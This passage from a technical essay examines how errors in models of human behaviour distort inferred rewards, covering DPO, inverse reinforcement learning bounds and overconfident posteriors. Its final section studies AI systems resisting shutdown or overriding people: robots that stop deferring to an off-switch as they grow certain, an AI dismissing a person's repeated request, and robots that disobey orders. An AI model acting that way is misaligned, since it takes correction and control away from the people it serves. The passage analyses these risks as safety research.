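Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO can reverse people's preferences even when people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and the misspecification comes entirely from the limits of the policy. Their example has three answers, whose rewards amount to 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^(−θ) for A, e^θ for B and 1 for C, so making B more likely always makes A less likely. The reference policy has θ = 0, which makes all three answers equally likely.

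Suppose that 90 per cent of the comparisons are between B and C, and 5 per cent are of each other kind. People prefer B to C 73 per cent of the time, and DPO can fit this only by raising θ. The minimum is at implicit rewards of −0.60 for A, 0.60 for B and 0 for C, so the best answer comes out as the worst. The fitted model predicts that people prefer B to A 77 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 27 per cent. With κ = 1, the policies are:

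| Policy | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, 90% of comparisons between B and C | 16% | 54% | 30% | 0.87 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1.42 |

If the other two pairs share the remaining comparisons equally, DPO makes A less likely than B when more than about 65 per cent of comparisons are between B and C. The trained policy is then worse than the reference. RLHF is limited to the same one-parameter policies, but its first stage can represent the true rewards, and its second stage finds the best of these policies for those rewards.

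Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO, which adds an auxiliary number to the implicit reward of each answer in the data. These numbers may vary only in ways that would leave the RLHF solution unchanged when the penalty is strong. In the example, A and B must therefore have the same auxiliary number. If it is 1.5 for both and 0 for C, implicit rewards of 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B reproduce the true reward differences exactly. Because the fit is now perfect, the frequency of each comparison no longer matters. The policy matches RLHF's in the limit of large κ. At κ = 1 it moves in the right direction but gives A a probability of only 51 per cent, compared with 66 per cent under RLHF.

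They tested AuxDPO on three small language models. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general preference data raised its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, from 25.4 per cent to 27.1 with DPO and 39.3 with AuxDPO. When the training data came from the benchmark itself, accuracy was 46.6 per cent with DPO and 52.0 with AuxDPO. AuxDPO beat DPO throughout, although a rival method did better in one test on a smaller Llama model. The results are stronger evidence that AuxDPO works than that the explanation for it is right, because the two extra numbers it adds for every comparison could also help training in other ways.

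A larger language model would reduce this kind of misspecification but could not remove every kind. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that under any scoring rule, however flexible, the reward differences between three answers (A to B, B to C and C back to A) add up to zero. The person who slips on one choice in twenty, whatever the stakes, does not fit this pattern, so no policy could match her judgements exactly.

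A correct estimate of people's preferences does not guarantee a policy that follows them, either. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study reference policies that strongly favour the worse answer. When κ is 1 and people's reward for A is 1 higher than for B, a reference that makes B 20 times as likely as A leads to an optimal RLHF policy that still makes B about 7.4 times as likely. Minimising the DPO loss gives the same ratio with an unrestricted policy and unlimited Bradley–Terry data, although Yang and colleagues argue that the two methods have fundamentally different objectives in such cases. In both methods the inferred reward difference is correct, but the penalty keeps the policy close enough to the reference that it still favours B. Their stronger point is that, in practice, DPO's gradient can become weak before the policy comes to favour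 the better answer.

### When prediction is the goal

These problems don't matter if the observer only wants to predict choices in the same situations. Among the parameter values in the model, the KL minimiser has the lowest expected log-loss on new choices from the same source. For example, a café that orders its stock a month ahead needs to know how many cold drinks its customers will buy, and the model without temperature predicts that number correctly. The owner can ignore the fact that the model's "reward difference" of zero doesn't match anyone's taste on any day. Averaging over the whole posterior may improve the predictions further, but that is no reason to look for truer preferences.

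The same applies to imitation, in which an artificial agent learns to act as a person does without estimating the person's rewards. If a developer wants a program to reproduce a driver's behaviour on the roads where the driver was recorded, the policy with the smallest KL divergence is a sensible target. Steinhardt and Evans note that imitation becomes harder when the machine faces different tasks from the person. For example, recordings of people driving in the 1930s would be an awkward basis for a self-driving car.

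Imitation also copies mistakes. A program that imitated Alice perfectly would leave every paper until the ninth day. This would be ideal for forecasting when her papers would arrive, but if she wanted help writing them, she would probably prefer a program that started on the first day. Such a program needs information about what she values and where her behaviour departs from it.

DPO falls between these two uses. It trains a model to predict people's judgements accurately, but developers use that model to generate new answers. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) warns that DPO can perform worse when the model's own answers differ from those in the preference data. RLHF can reduce this problem because its reward model scores the model's new answers during training.

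### Judging preferences by counterfactual predictions

Steinhardt proposes still judging a parameter value by how well it predicts, but across many counterfactual situations, meaning ones that could arise but are not in the data. A good value must then correctly capture any feature of a person's utility function that would affect her actions in at least one of these situations.

This works well for the person with 99 dull days. With q = 0.94, each project lowers the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the goal hypothesis by 0.59. Suppose people sometimes offer her a shortcut and she always takes it. Her choice has probability 0.94 under the goal hypothesis and 0.01 under the other, so each offer raises the ratio by 4.5. One offer for every seven projects would reverse the result.

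An observer could test Alice in a similar way by asking her, a month ahead, to commit to writing a paper on a particular day. With k = 2, the effort and the reward both look small at that distance, but the reward looks larger than the effort, so she accepts. A rational planner with an R of 0.5 would refuse.

In other cases, no parameter value passes the test. The person who picks the better option 90 per cent of the time, whether the reward gap is 1 or 3, has a best-fitting preference strength of 2.20 for small gaps and 0.73 for large ones. The posterior's limit depends on how much each situation counts, so someone has to decide that. The observer could instead choose the value whose worst case is least bad, about 1.19, which does not depend on how common each gap is. But this value is only a compromise, because it implies that she picks the better option 77 per cent of the time for small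 gaps and 97 per cent for large ones, rather than 90 per cent for both.

Steinhardt concedes that it is unclear how to train a model for good counterfactual predictions, since nobody observes the counterfactuals. But researchers can sometimes check an estimate in a second real situation. *Now or later* fits a model of discounting, effort and the chance of success to students' work over a semester. The inferred discount factors correlate with the students' choices in a separate task about delayed money and with their own reports of impulsivity and procrastination, which suggests that the parameter captures something stable about the students. But these correlations cannot show that the inferred values are right, or how much each student cared about the work.

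A comment below Steinhardt's essay argues that the underlying problem is not misspecification but data too limited to identify the latent variable. For the shortcut, the two diagnoses are much the same, because richer data would settle the matter. But Steinhardt and Evans give an example that even unlimited counterfactual data would not settle. Bob, a long-term smoker, would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he denies the health risks or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour accurately in a wide range of situations. Steinhardt and Evans still think an AI system helping Bob should not offer him cigarettes at random moments, because he may smoke out of addiction without valuing it.

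The textbook with the code for Alice's example describes another smoker, Fred, who knows the risks and has tried to quit several times. An observer can learn from those attempts that he has some wish to stop. Bob's behaviour contains no such evidence, so the observer has to make an assumption about his biases, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone cannot supply that kind of assumption. So although Steinhardt's test can reject parameter values that predict badly, a value that passes it may still misdescribe what the person wants.

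Steinhardt and Evans discuss narrowing the test so that an observer aims to predict only the choices people make after they have had time to think, taken advice or tried the options. Those choices may reflect people's values better. The narrower test would favour what Alice agrees to a month ahead over what she does on the day. It might also help with Bob, if enough reflection would change his mind about smoking. Someone still has to specify what counts as enough reflection, and Steinhardt and Evans consider it an unsolved problem to turn the idea into a practical and safe algorithm.

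## How large the errors in inferred rewards can be

No behavioural model describes people exactly, so the value of preference inference depends on how errors in the model affect the inferred rewards. If a slightly wrong model always led to only slightly wrong rewards, better psychological models would steadily improve the estimates. Theorems published between 2022 and 2024 seem to conflict on whether small model errors always lead to small reward errors. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how error is measured and which reward functions the observer can consider.

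### Rewards that rank policies alike

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer with unlimited data. A function g maps the person's true reward function R to her actual policy, g(R). The observer assumes a different function, f, and settles on some reward function R′ with f(R′) = g(R). Skalse and Abate require such an R′ to exist, so the observer's model fits the behaviour perfectly and the smallest KL divergence is zero. The model is wrong only about which rewards produce the behaviour, so no test of fit could reveal the mistake. This case is common because the Boltzmann-rational model with unrestricted rewards can reproduce any policy that gives every action a positive probability.

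R′ can be useful without being equal to R. Skalse and Abate treat two reward functions as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that two functions are equivalent exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward.

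The condition for robustness is then short. Suppose that f itself never confuses reward functions that rank policies differently. The observer infers an equivalent reward function for everyone whom g describes if and only if

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R

where t replaces each reward function with an equivalent one. In other words, the person must behave exactly as the model predicts for someone with equivalent rewards. For the Boltzmann-rational model, this allows a wrong rationality coefficient and nothing else.

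The model can be wrong in more ways if the observer only needs to know which policies are optimal. It still identifies these correctly for anyone who takes every action with some positive probability and, in every situation, takes the best action most often, because it treats the most frequent action as the best one. Someone who makes a mistake in one choice out of twenty meets this condition, but Alice, who put off her paper for eight days, does not, because on most days she didn't do what her own rewards favoured. A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any misspecification, even by this weaker standard.

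Suppose a diner values three dishes at 2, 1 and 0, and the restaurant prints the third at the top of the menu. This position adds 1.5 to the dish's apparent value when she chooses, but doesn't change how much she enjoys it. With β = 1, she orders the first dish about half the time, the second 19 per cent of the time and the third 31 per cent. The observer infers values of 2, 1 and 1.5. An assistant using these values will order her favourite when it is available, but if the kitchen runs out of it, the assistant will order the third dish, which she likes least.

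### A distance between reward functions

Testing whether two reward functions are equivalent does not distinguish a small error from a large one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore use a distance called STARC. They replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and by moving reward between outcomes, scale both replacements to length one, and take half the straight-line distance between them. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. If the replacements are at right angles, the distance is 0.71.

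A small distance limits the damage from acting on the inferred rewards. If someone switches to a policy that scores at least as high under these rewards, the loss in true reward is at most a constant times the distance times the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies.

With a single choice, standardising means subtracting the average value and rescaling. The diner's true values become proportional to (1, 0, −1) and the inferred ones to (1, −1, 0), which gives a distance of 0.5. With the same menu, the distance is only 0.02 for a diner with values of 20, 10 and 0. For a diner who hardly cares which dish they get, with values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, it is 0.96, which means the inferred preferences are almost the reverse of the true ones.

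As in the exact case, the condition is that g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R under consideration, but t may now move each reward function by up to ε. The observer's error never exceeds ε if and only if some such t exists. If it does, the observer infers something equivalent to t(R), which is within ε of R. Conversely, if the error never exceeds ε, we can define t(R) as whatever the observer would infer from the behaviour of someone with rewards R. The menu effect fails this condition for any ε below 0.96 if the diners under consideration include some who hardly care.

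The 2024 paper's result on small errors generalises this. Suppose the person's policy is always within a small amount δ of the one the model predicts. Skalse and Abate prove that if the model is continuous, meaning that small changes in rewards produce small changes in behaviour, no δ above zero guarantees a distance below 1. For example, under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose reward is 0.02 higher for A than for B picks A 50.5 per cent of the time. If a habit lowers this to 49.5 per cent, the observer infers that her reward is 0.02 higher for B, and the distance is 1.

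She loses only 0.02 by acting on that mistake, however. The distance is large because it measures the loss relative to what is at stake, which is also 0.02. Skalse and Abate anticipate the reply that such weak preferences are rare, and show that requiring reward functions to have a minimum size does not help, because potential shaping can supply that size without affecting any choice. Setting both a minimum and a maximum size for the standardised reward functions would help, because those within the limits would form a compact set. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, any two of them a given distance apart would then lead to policies that differ by at least some fixed amount.

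### A discount factor that is off by 0.01

Wrong parameters in the model can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards even when the stakes are high. In 2023, Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can change which policies the inferred rewards make optimal. They expected a small mistake to leave the ranking of policies similar, but the 2024 paper proves that, however small the mistake, no model with the usual invariances can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards. For the discount factor, the only exception is an environment in which actions don't affect what happens next.

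For example, suppose two men in the hall with two doors both value the kitchen at 1. The first wants nothing else. The second also gains 180 when he steps onto the porch and loses 200 when he walks on to the garden, which is the only way off the porch. Both discount by 0.9 per step. The porch route is worth 180 − 0.9 × 200 = 0 to the second man, as it is to the first, so the two behave identically.

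An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.89 values the second man's porch route at 180 − 0.89 × 200 = 2, which is more than the kitchen. Under this assumption, the two men want to go through different doors. Since they behave the same way, the observer's inference must be wrong about at least one of them. If the observer assumed 0.899 instead, the example would need gains and losses ten times as large, which an unrestricted set of reward functions allows.

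Mistakes about transition probabilities cause a similar problem. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent moves on a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands directly right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these outcomes, and another might give −1 for landing directly right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for a step to the right. If leftward moves get the opposite rewards, an observer who thinks the grid is not slippery will see the two functions as opposites.

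Excluding implausible rewards might prevent errors like these. For example, if only one transition in the environment can carry a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal, so the part of the negative result that concerns discounting no longer applies. But the remaining set must still include the person's true rewards, which Skalse and Abate note is hard to ensure. They also point out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an observer is unlikely to get the discount factor exactly right.

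### When the error is bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their observer uses maximum likelihood, which approaches the same KL minimiser as the posterior when that minimiser is unique. They measure reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters, and model error by the KL divergence between the person's policy and the policy the model predicts for her true rewards.

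For any finite record of continuous actions and any behavioural model, it is possible to construct a person whose behaviour diverges from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation, but whose inferred rewards have a squared error more than half the largest possible. This holds even though the recorded actions are the ones she is most likely to take.

The construction makes the person unusually likely to choose exactly the actions in the record. In the paper's example, actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ near 0 means that she prefers low numbers. She also has a quirk that multiplies the probability density by a billion in a tiny interval around one high number. If the record contains only that number, the observer infers a θ near 1.

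This result does not describe the long run. If the quirk adds only 0.01 to the KL divergence, she chooses from that interval about once in 2,000 times. A long record from her would contain almost only ordinary choices, and the estimate would end up close to the truth. Hong and colleagues regard the construction as adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice.

Their positive result assumes that the log-loss of every choice curves upwards in the parameters at a rate of at least some c > 0. For unlimited data, the bound then follows in two lines. Let θ₀ be the true parameter value, θ* the KL minimiser and h the KL rate. Because the expected log-loss has its minimum at θ* and curves upwards at least at rate c,

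(c/2) · ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² ≤ h(θ₀) − h(θ*) ≤ h(θ₀)

and so ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · h(θ₀). The squared error is therefore at most proportional to the model's divergence from the person's behaviour at her true rewards. The error itself shrinks more slowly, since a divergence a hundred times smaller reduces the bound on it only by a factor of ten.

Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by 1, but the person picks A 75 per cent of the time instead of the 73 per cent that Bradley–Terry predicts. The divergence is 0.0009. If the observer allows reward differences between −2 and 2, c is 0.105 and the bound on the error is 0.13. The observer infers a difference of 1.10, so the actual error is 0.10. If the observer allows differences between −5 and 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the bound rises to 0.53, although the inferred difference is the same.

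Hong and colleagues state the bound for an average over finite records. They define the true parameter value as the one that best fits the same record under the correct model of the person's behaviour, so the bound leaves out sampling error. The last step of their proof also treats choices made under the true parameters as if they came from the estimated ones. The argument above for unlimited data avoids this gap.

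The curvature condition often fails when choices have later consequences. Hong and colleagues give a small grid example in which going up is best if a parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The log-loss of going up therefore rises and then falls as the parameter increases, so it cannot curve upwards everywhere. The condition also fails whenever potential shaping leaves some direction of the rewards undetermined, because the log-loss is flat in that direction and c is zero.

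### Experiments with simulated pilots and real ones

Hong and colleagues tested whether the relationship holds for more natural mistakes. In three grid environments, an agent could walk to a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, while avoiding lava. Its moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal, which it estimated from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the chance of going astray, and others discounted the future too heavily. In each case, when the divergence between the model and the behaviour was small, the error in the reward was also small. The researchers calculated the visit frequencies exactly, so these results are for unlimited data.

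The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was, using 10,000 observations at a time. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines, and others had not finished learning the game.

For a test with real people, the researchers recorded ten players and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to neglect gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's model was a mixture of this human policy and a near-optimal one. As the share of the human policy grew, the error in the inferred position fell without sudden jumps. The lack of jumps is the informative finding, because the error was bound to be small once the model matched the human policy completely. The test covered only one path from a bad model to a perfect one, and only one number was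 unknown. It also treated the imitation of the ten players as the truth, which may hide differences between them.

### How far the two groups disagree

Skalse and Abate make three objections to this work. The first is that the distance between parameters can be misleading. For example, reward differences of 0.02 and −0.02 are close but imply opposite preferences, while differences of 1 and 10 are far apart but rank the options the same way. The other two are that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward function and that it is unclear when the curvature condition holds.

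Hong and colleagues compared the rewards directly because observers often want to use inferred rewards in a new environment, and in some environments a tiny difference in rewards causes a large loss. The STARC distance avoids this problem by fixing the environment in advance, but a small distance in one environment therefore guarantees nothing about another.

The theorems don't contradict each other because they address different questions. Skalse and Abate ask whether the observer's error stays small whatever the person wants, and they find counterexamples with very faint preferences or enormous rewards that cancel. Hong and colleagues ask how far the estimate moves for a given person when the data determine the rewards, and their assumptions exclude cancelling rewards. In their grid environments, a wrong discount factor did little harm because only the value of the goal was unknown. An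 observer who fits a neural network to rewards in every state lacks that protection unless the prior or the training method provides it.

Having few parameters does not guarantee a small error either. In the DPO example with three answers, a policy with a single parameter ranked the best answer last because that parameter could not express the true rewards. The bound of Hong and colleagues still holds in such cases, but it allows a large error because the divergence is large.

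### Wrong choice sets

Some mistakes are much worse than others. Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who demonstrates a path across a grid with patches of lava, and a robot that may be wrong about which paths she could have chosen. They varied whether the robot's list of paths was too short, too long or partly different from hers, and whether the best path was available to her. They ran 24 trials over four grids for each combination. In each trial, the robot saw one demonstration and planned its own path using the average of its posterior. They measured regret, which is the true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew her options.

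| Robot's list of options | Best path available to her? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of hers | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some she lacks | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some she lacks | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake usually made no difference to the robot's plan. The mean in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret. The highest was 24.7, while reaching the goal was worth only 2. In these cases the person has only bad paths and picks the least bad one, but the robot's list happens to contain only better alternatives. Her path is longer and crosses more lava than any on the list, so the robot infers that she prefers long paths and lava.

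The first two rows mirror each other because exchanging the person's list with the robot's reverses the sign of the regret, provided she would demonstrate the same path from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is therefore zero when both assignments of the lists are equally likely. A mistake can help by making the robot more confident of something that happens to be true.

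They suggest that designers should prefer a long list because it makes the disastrous combination less likely, but a long list was the problem in the example of the shopper who noticed only one packet of peanuts. They also tested a plausible human bias, in which the person considers only paths that end at the goal because the word "goal" suggests this to her. The regret was 0.67 even though the robot's list contained just one extra path, which avoided the lava.

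These results are for a single demonstration by a simulated person who always picks her best available path. The averages do not carry over to long records. A robot that makes the same mistake each time she buys peanuts becomes more certain of its wrong conclusion with every purchase. A mistake that doesn't change how the robot ranks her options, however, may never affect its plans.

### A wrong rationality coefficient

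With unlimited data, a wrong rationality coefficient leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because the observer compensates by rescaling the rewards. With little data, it can cause serious errors in the inferred rewards. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) compared observers that set the coefficient to 1, knew the true value, or estimated it beforehand. For the estimate, a simulated person answered five queries for each of four known reward functions. Each observer then inferred a new reward function from five more answers, choosing among 1,000 candidates on a grid. When the person's answers were very noisy, the observer that assumed a coefficient of 1 did much worse than the other two, which did about equally well.

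Overestimating the coefficient was more harmful than underestimating it. Suppose a person's true coefficient is 0.5, and an observer wants to know whether the person's reward for A is 1 above or 1 below that for B. The person picks the better option 62 per cent of the time, so in 28 per cent of five-choice records, they pick the worse option more often. If they pick it three times out of five, an observer who assumes a coefficient of 0.5 gets odds of only 1.6 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, while one who assumes 5 gets odds of 148 to 1. After 200 choices, fewer than one record in 5,000 has a misleading majority, so the assumed coefficient hardly matters.

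Ghosal and colleagues recommend assuming a low value for the coefficient when no good estimate is available. This advice suits short records, but it can fail in long ones if the prior limits the size of the rewards. Suppose one pair of options differs by 2 and another by 1, and the person's coefficient is 5. An observer who assumes a coefficient of 1 needs differences of 10 and 5 to explain her choices. If the prior rules out differences above 5, the observer will infer that both differences are 5, and more data will not correct the error.

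A single coefficient may also not fit every kind of evidence. People may find it easier to compare two routes than to demonstrate one, and no rescaling of the rewards can correct both coefficients at once. Ghosal and colleagues found that an observer learns more from comparisons than from demonstrations when people are very noisy, and more from demonstrations when they are more reliable. The coefficient therefore affects which questions an observer should ask. Ghosal and colleagues also report that estimating the coefficient from data improved inference when simulated people had systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, and in a study with human participants. The standard likelihood that Bajgar and colleagues used in 2026 has one coefficient for all of an expert's actions.

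### Experts who are slightly mistaken

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that accounts for both limited data and a mistaken expert. The observer chooses the environments in which the expert demonstrates a task, which can expose rewards that cancel out in a single environment. For example, if someone blocks the path to the garden, the man who gains 180 on the porch will still rush there, while the man who wants only the kitchen will not.

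The expert in this model maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, which for a single choice gives the Boltzmann-rational formula. Villin and colleagues let the expert act on a reward function slightly different from the true one. If an agent then uses the inferred rewards in any of the available environments, its loss is, up to a constant factor, at most

(estimation error) + ε

The estimation error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. More demonstrations do not reduce ε, which is the expert's own loss from acting on the wrong rewards in the environment where that loss is largest. The learned rewards can therefore be about as good as the expert's behaviour, but the bound gives no reason to expect better.

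This expert behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone with nearby rewards, which is the kind of error that Skalse and Abate's condition allows. The bound does not cover a person like Alice, whose delays do not come from a slightly different reward function. The requirement that the rewards be nearby is also strict. With ten steps per demonstration, a coefficient of 1 and features no larger than 1, the two lists of reward weights may differ by at most 1/110 in the directions that the demonstrations can reveal.

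A wrong rationality coefficient fits this description because it has the same effect as multiplying the rewards by a constant. The bound on ε grows with the square of the relative error, so a 50 per cent error makes the bound 25 times as large as a 10 per cent error does. Suppose the expert chooses once between A and B, whose rewards differ by 1, and the observer assumes a coefficient of 1 when the expert's is 1.5. The observer infers a difference of 1.5, and an agent that uses it picks A 82 per cent of the time instead of 73. The resulting loss is 0.021, compared with a bound of 0.049.

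The loss arises only because the objective includes the bonus for randomness. The agent does better on reward alone, since it picks the better option more often. That is why Villin and colleagues find a loss from the same mistake, while Skalse and Abate, who compare only how reward functions rank policies, find none.

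## How certain the posterior becomes, and what can be done about it

A posterior that concentrates on a wrong answer narrows about as fast as one that concentrates on the truth. In a smooth model with finitely many parameters, its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observed choices, so a hundred times as many choices make it ten times narrower. When the model is wrong, however, the width can be a poor guide to how far the estimate is likely to be from the KL minimiser.

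### The shape of the posterior near the minimiser

For correct models, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem states that the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, θ̂. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, extended this to wrong ones. With enough independent observations,

posterior ≈ Normal(θ̂, V⁻¹/n)

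in the sense that the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set goes to zero. Here V is the expected curvature of the log-loss at the KL minimiser θ*, meaning the second derivative of R(θ), or the matrix of second derivatives if there are several parameters.

The normal shape appears because any smooth function looks like a parabola near its lowest point:

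n · R_n(θ) ≈ n · R_n(θ̂) + (n/2) · V · (θ − θ̂)²

The likelihood is the exponential of minus this expression, so it is a normal curve with variance 1/(nV). The prior is almost constant over such a narrow region, so it barely affects the posterior.

The theorem requires a single minimiser θ* in the interior of the parameter space, a positive V and a log-likelihood that is smooth enough near θ*. The prior density must be continuous and positive near θ*, and the posterior must shrink towards θ* at the rate 1/√n. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that it shrinks at this rate if, among other conditions, statistical tests can separate θ* from distant parameter values. Such tests exist if the parameter space is compact and a continuity condition holds.

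How much θ̂ itself varies from one record to another depends on a second quantity. The score of a choice is the derivative of its log-probability with respect to θ, and J is the variance of the score at θ*. The average score over n independent choices has mean zero and variance J/n at θ*. Raising θ by a small amount lowers the average score by V times that amount, and θ̂ is the point where the average is exactly zero. It is therefore at a distance of about (average score)/V from θ*, and its variance is

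V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n

Statisticians call this the sandwich formula. If the model is correct, J equals V and the formula reduces to V⁻¹/n, the variance of the posterior. If the model is wrong, the two variances generally differ.

### An interval that is too narrow

For the person who picks the better option 90 per cent of the time, whether the gap in reward is 1 or 3, the KL minimiser is 1.02 when both gaps are equally common. If the fitted model predicts an accuracy of s at a gap of g, the curvature of the log-loss at that gap is g² · s · (1 − s), and the expected squared score is g² · (0.09 + (0.9 − s)²).

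| Gap | Fitted accuracy | Curvature | Expected squared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.195 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.386 | 0.837 |
| Average | | V = 0.29 | J = 0.48 |

Most of the difference comes from the large gaps. Under the fitted model, she would make a mistake there less than 5 per cent of the time, but she makes one 10 per cent of the time, and each of these mistakes changes the estimate a lot.

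After 1,000 choices, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.059, but the standard deviation of the estimate across records is 0.075, which is 1.28 times as large. A nominal 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 posterior standard deviations either side of the estimate, which is only 1.53 times the estimate's standard deviation across records. The interval therefore contains the minimiser in about 87 per cent of records. More data would not improve this coverage, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate.

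The 87 per cent coverage applies when the gaps arrive in random order. If they come in runs, with the size changing after only 5 per cent of choices, coverage falls to about 72 per cent. At θ*, the average score is 0.165 when the gap is 1 and −0.165 when it is 3, so a run of equal gaps pushes the estimate in one direction. The resulting correlations between scores add about 0.49 to J. Under a correct model, the average score would be zero at both gaps, and runs would not lower coverage.

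Intervals can also be too wide. If Anna strictly alternates between tea and coffee, every record of 100 mornings contains exactly 50 teas. An observer who treats the mornings as independent still reports a 95 per cent interval from −0.39 to 0.39 for the reward difference. Kleijn and van der Vaart show with a normal model that intervals can be far too narrow or far too wide. If the model assumes a standard deviation of 1, a 95 per cent interval for the mean has 67 per cent coverage when the true standard deviation is 2, and above 99.9 per cent when it is 0.5.

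### What a corrected interval covers

An observer can estimate V and J from the record by averaging the curvature and the squared score at θ̂, and then use the sandwich variance. With one parameter, a generalised posterior with power V/J, here 0.61, makes the same correction. With several parameters, one power is generally not enough, because the posterior may be too narrow in some directions and too wide in others.

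Weighting the choices to represent a different population also calls for a correction. Thomas and colleagues point out that the weights can make the two variances differ even if the model is right. By their measure of effective data size, 1,000 choices with the weights from the earlier three-pairing example (3.33 and 0.74) are equivalent to about 620 unweighted choices.

None of these corrections moves the centre of the interval. After 10,000 choices in random order, a corrected interval for the erring person runs from about 0.97 to 1.07. It excludes both 2.20, the value that fits her choices at small gaps, and 0.73, the value that fits them at large gaps. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2026) quotes a 1982 warning from the econometrician Halbert White that such an estimator "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest".

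The variance may need no correction even when the answer is badly wrong. The café customer wants cold drinks on warm days and hot drinks on cool ones. If the weather varies independently from day to day, V and J are both exactly 0.25 in the model that ignores temperature, so the observer's 95 per cent interval contains the minimiser, a reward difference of zero, in 95 per cent of long records, even though the customer's actual reward difference is never zero.

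### Machines that defer because they are unsure

False certainty is a particular problem for one approach to AI safety, in which a machine lets people correct it because it does not know exactly what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied this in 2017 with the off-switch game, which the essay *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* explains. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows.) In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Let U be the action's value to the person, and let switching off be worth zero. If the person always decides correctly, proposing is worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as good as either alternative.

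If she decides wrongly 10 per cent of the time, the robot does better to propose an action than to take it only when the expected harm, the average of max(−U, 0), is more than a ninth of the expected benefit, the average of max(U, 0). Suppose the robot's posterior for U is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The expected harm is 0.083 and a ninth of the expected benefit is 0.120, so the robot acts without proposing first. If it widened its posterior by the factor of 1.28 from the earlier example, the figures would be 0.159 and 0.129, and it would propose the action instead.

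However, correcting the posterior's width only postpones the problem, because the posterior still narrows as data accumulate. When its standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5, the expected harm falls from 0.083 to 0.004. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, model a human with limited rationality and likewise find that the robot leaves its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utility. As the robot becomes certain, it loses this incentive to defer, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and others call the problem of fully updated deference. The loss may not matter if the robot has learned her preferences correctly, but if its model of her behaviour is wrong, it becomes just as certain of the wrong preferences.

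A comment by one of the essay's co-authors gives the example of an AI that is convinced someone loves vanilla ice cream and dismisses her request for chocolate as a bias. Suppose the odds favour vanilla by a million to one and, in the AI's model, people express their true preference 90 per cent of the time. Each request for chocolate divides the odds by nine, so she would have to ask seven times before the AI thought chocolate more likely.

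Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue that robots should sometimes disobey. For instance, a self-driving car should not hand over control when a child accidentally switches on manual driving. In their setup, a person gives orders, and a robot infers her preferences from them and decides whether to obey. If the robot's model is right, acting on its posterior mean is on average at least as good for her as blind obedience. As the robot learns, it comes to obey only the orders that serve her preferences.

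They then gave simulated robots the wrong list of features that the person might care about. When the list included extra features, the robots obeyed more than they would have with the right list, and still did better than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose list lacked relevant features obeyed too little, and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Suppose a robot thinks that only the size of a packet matters, and someone orders the middle one of three sizes because it tastes best. Whatever weight the robot gives to size, the middle packet never comes out as the best choice, so the robot will not fetch it.

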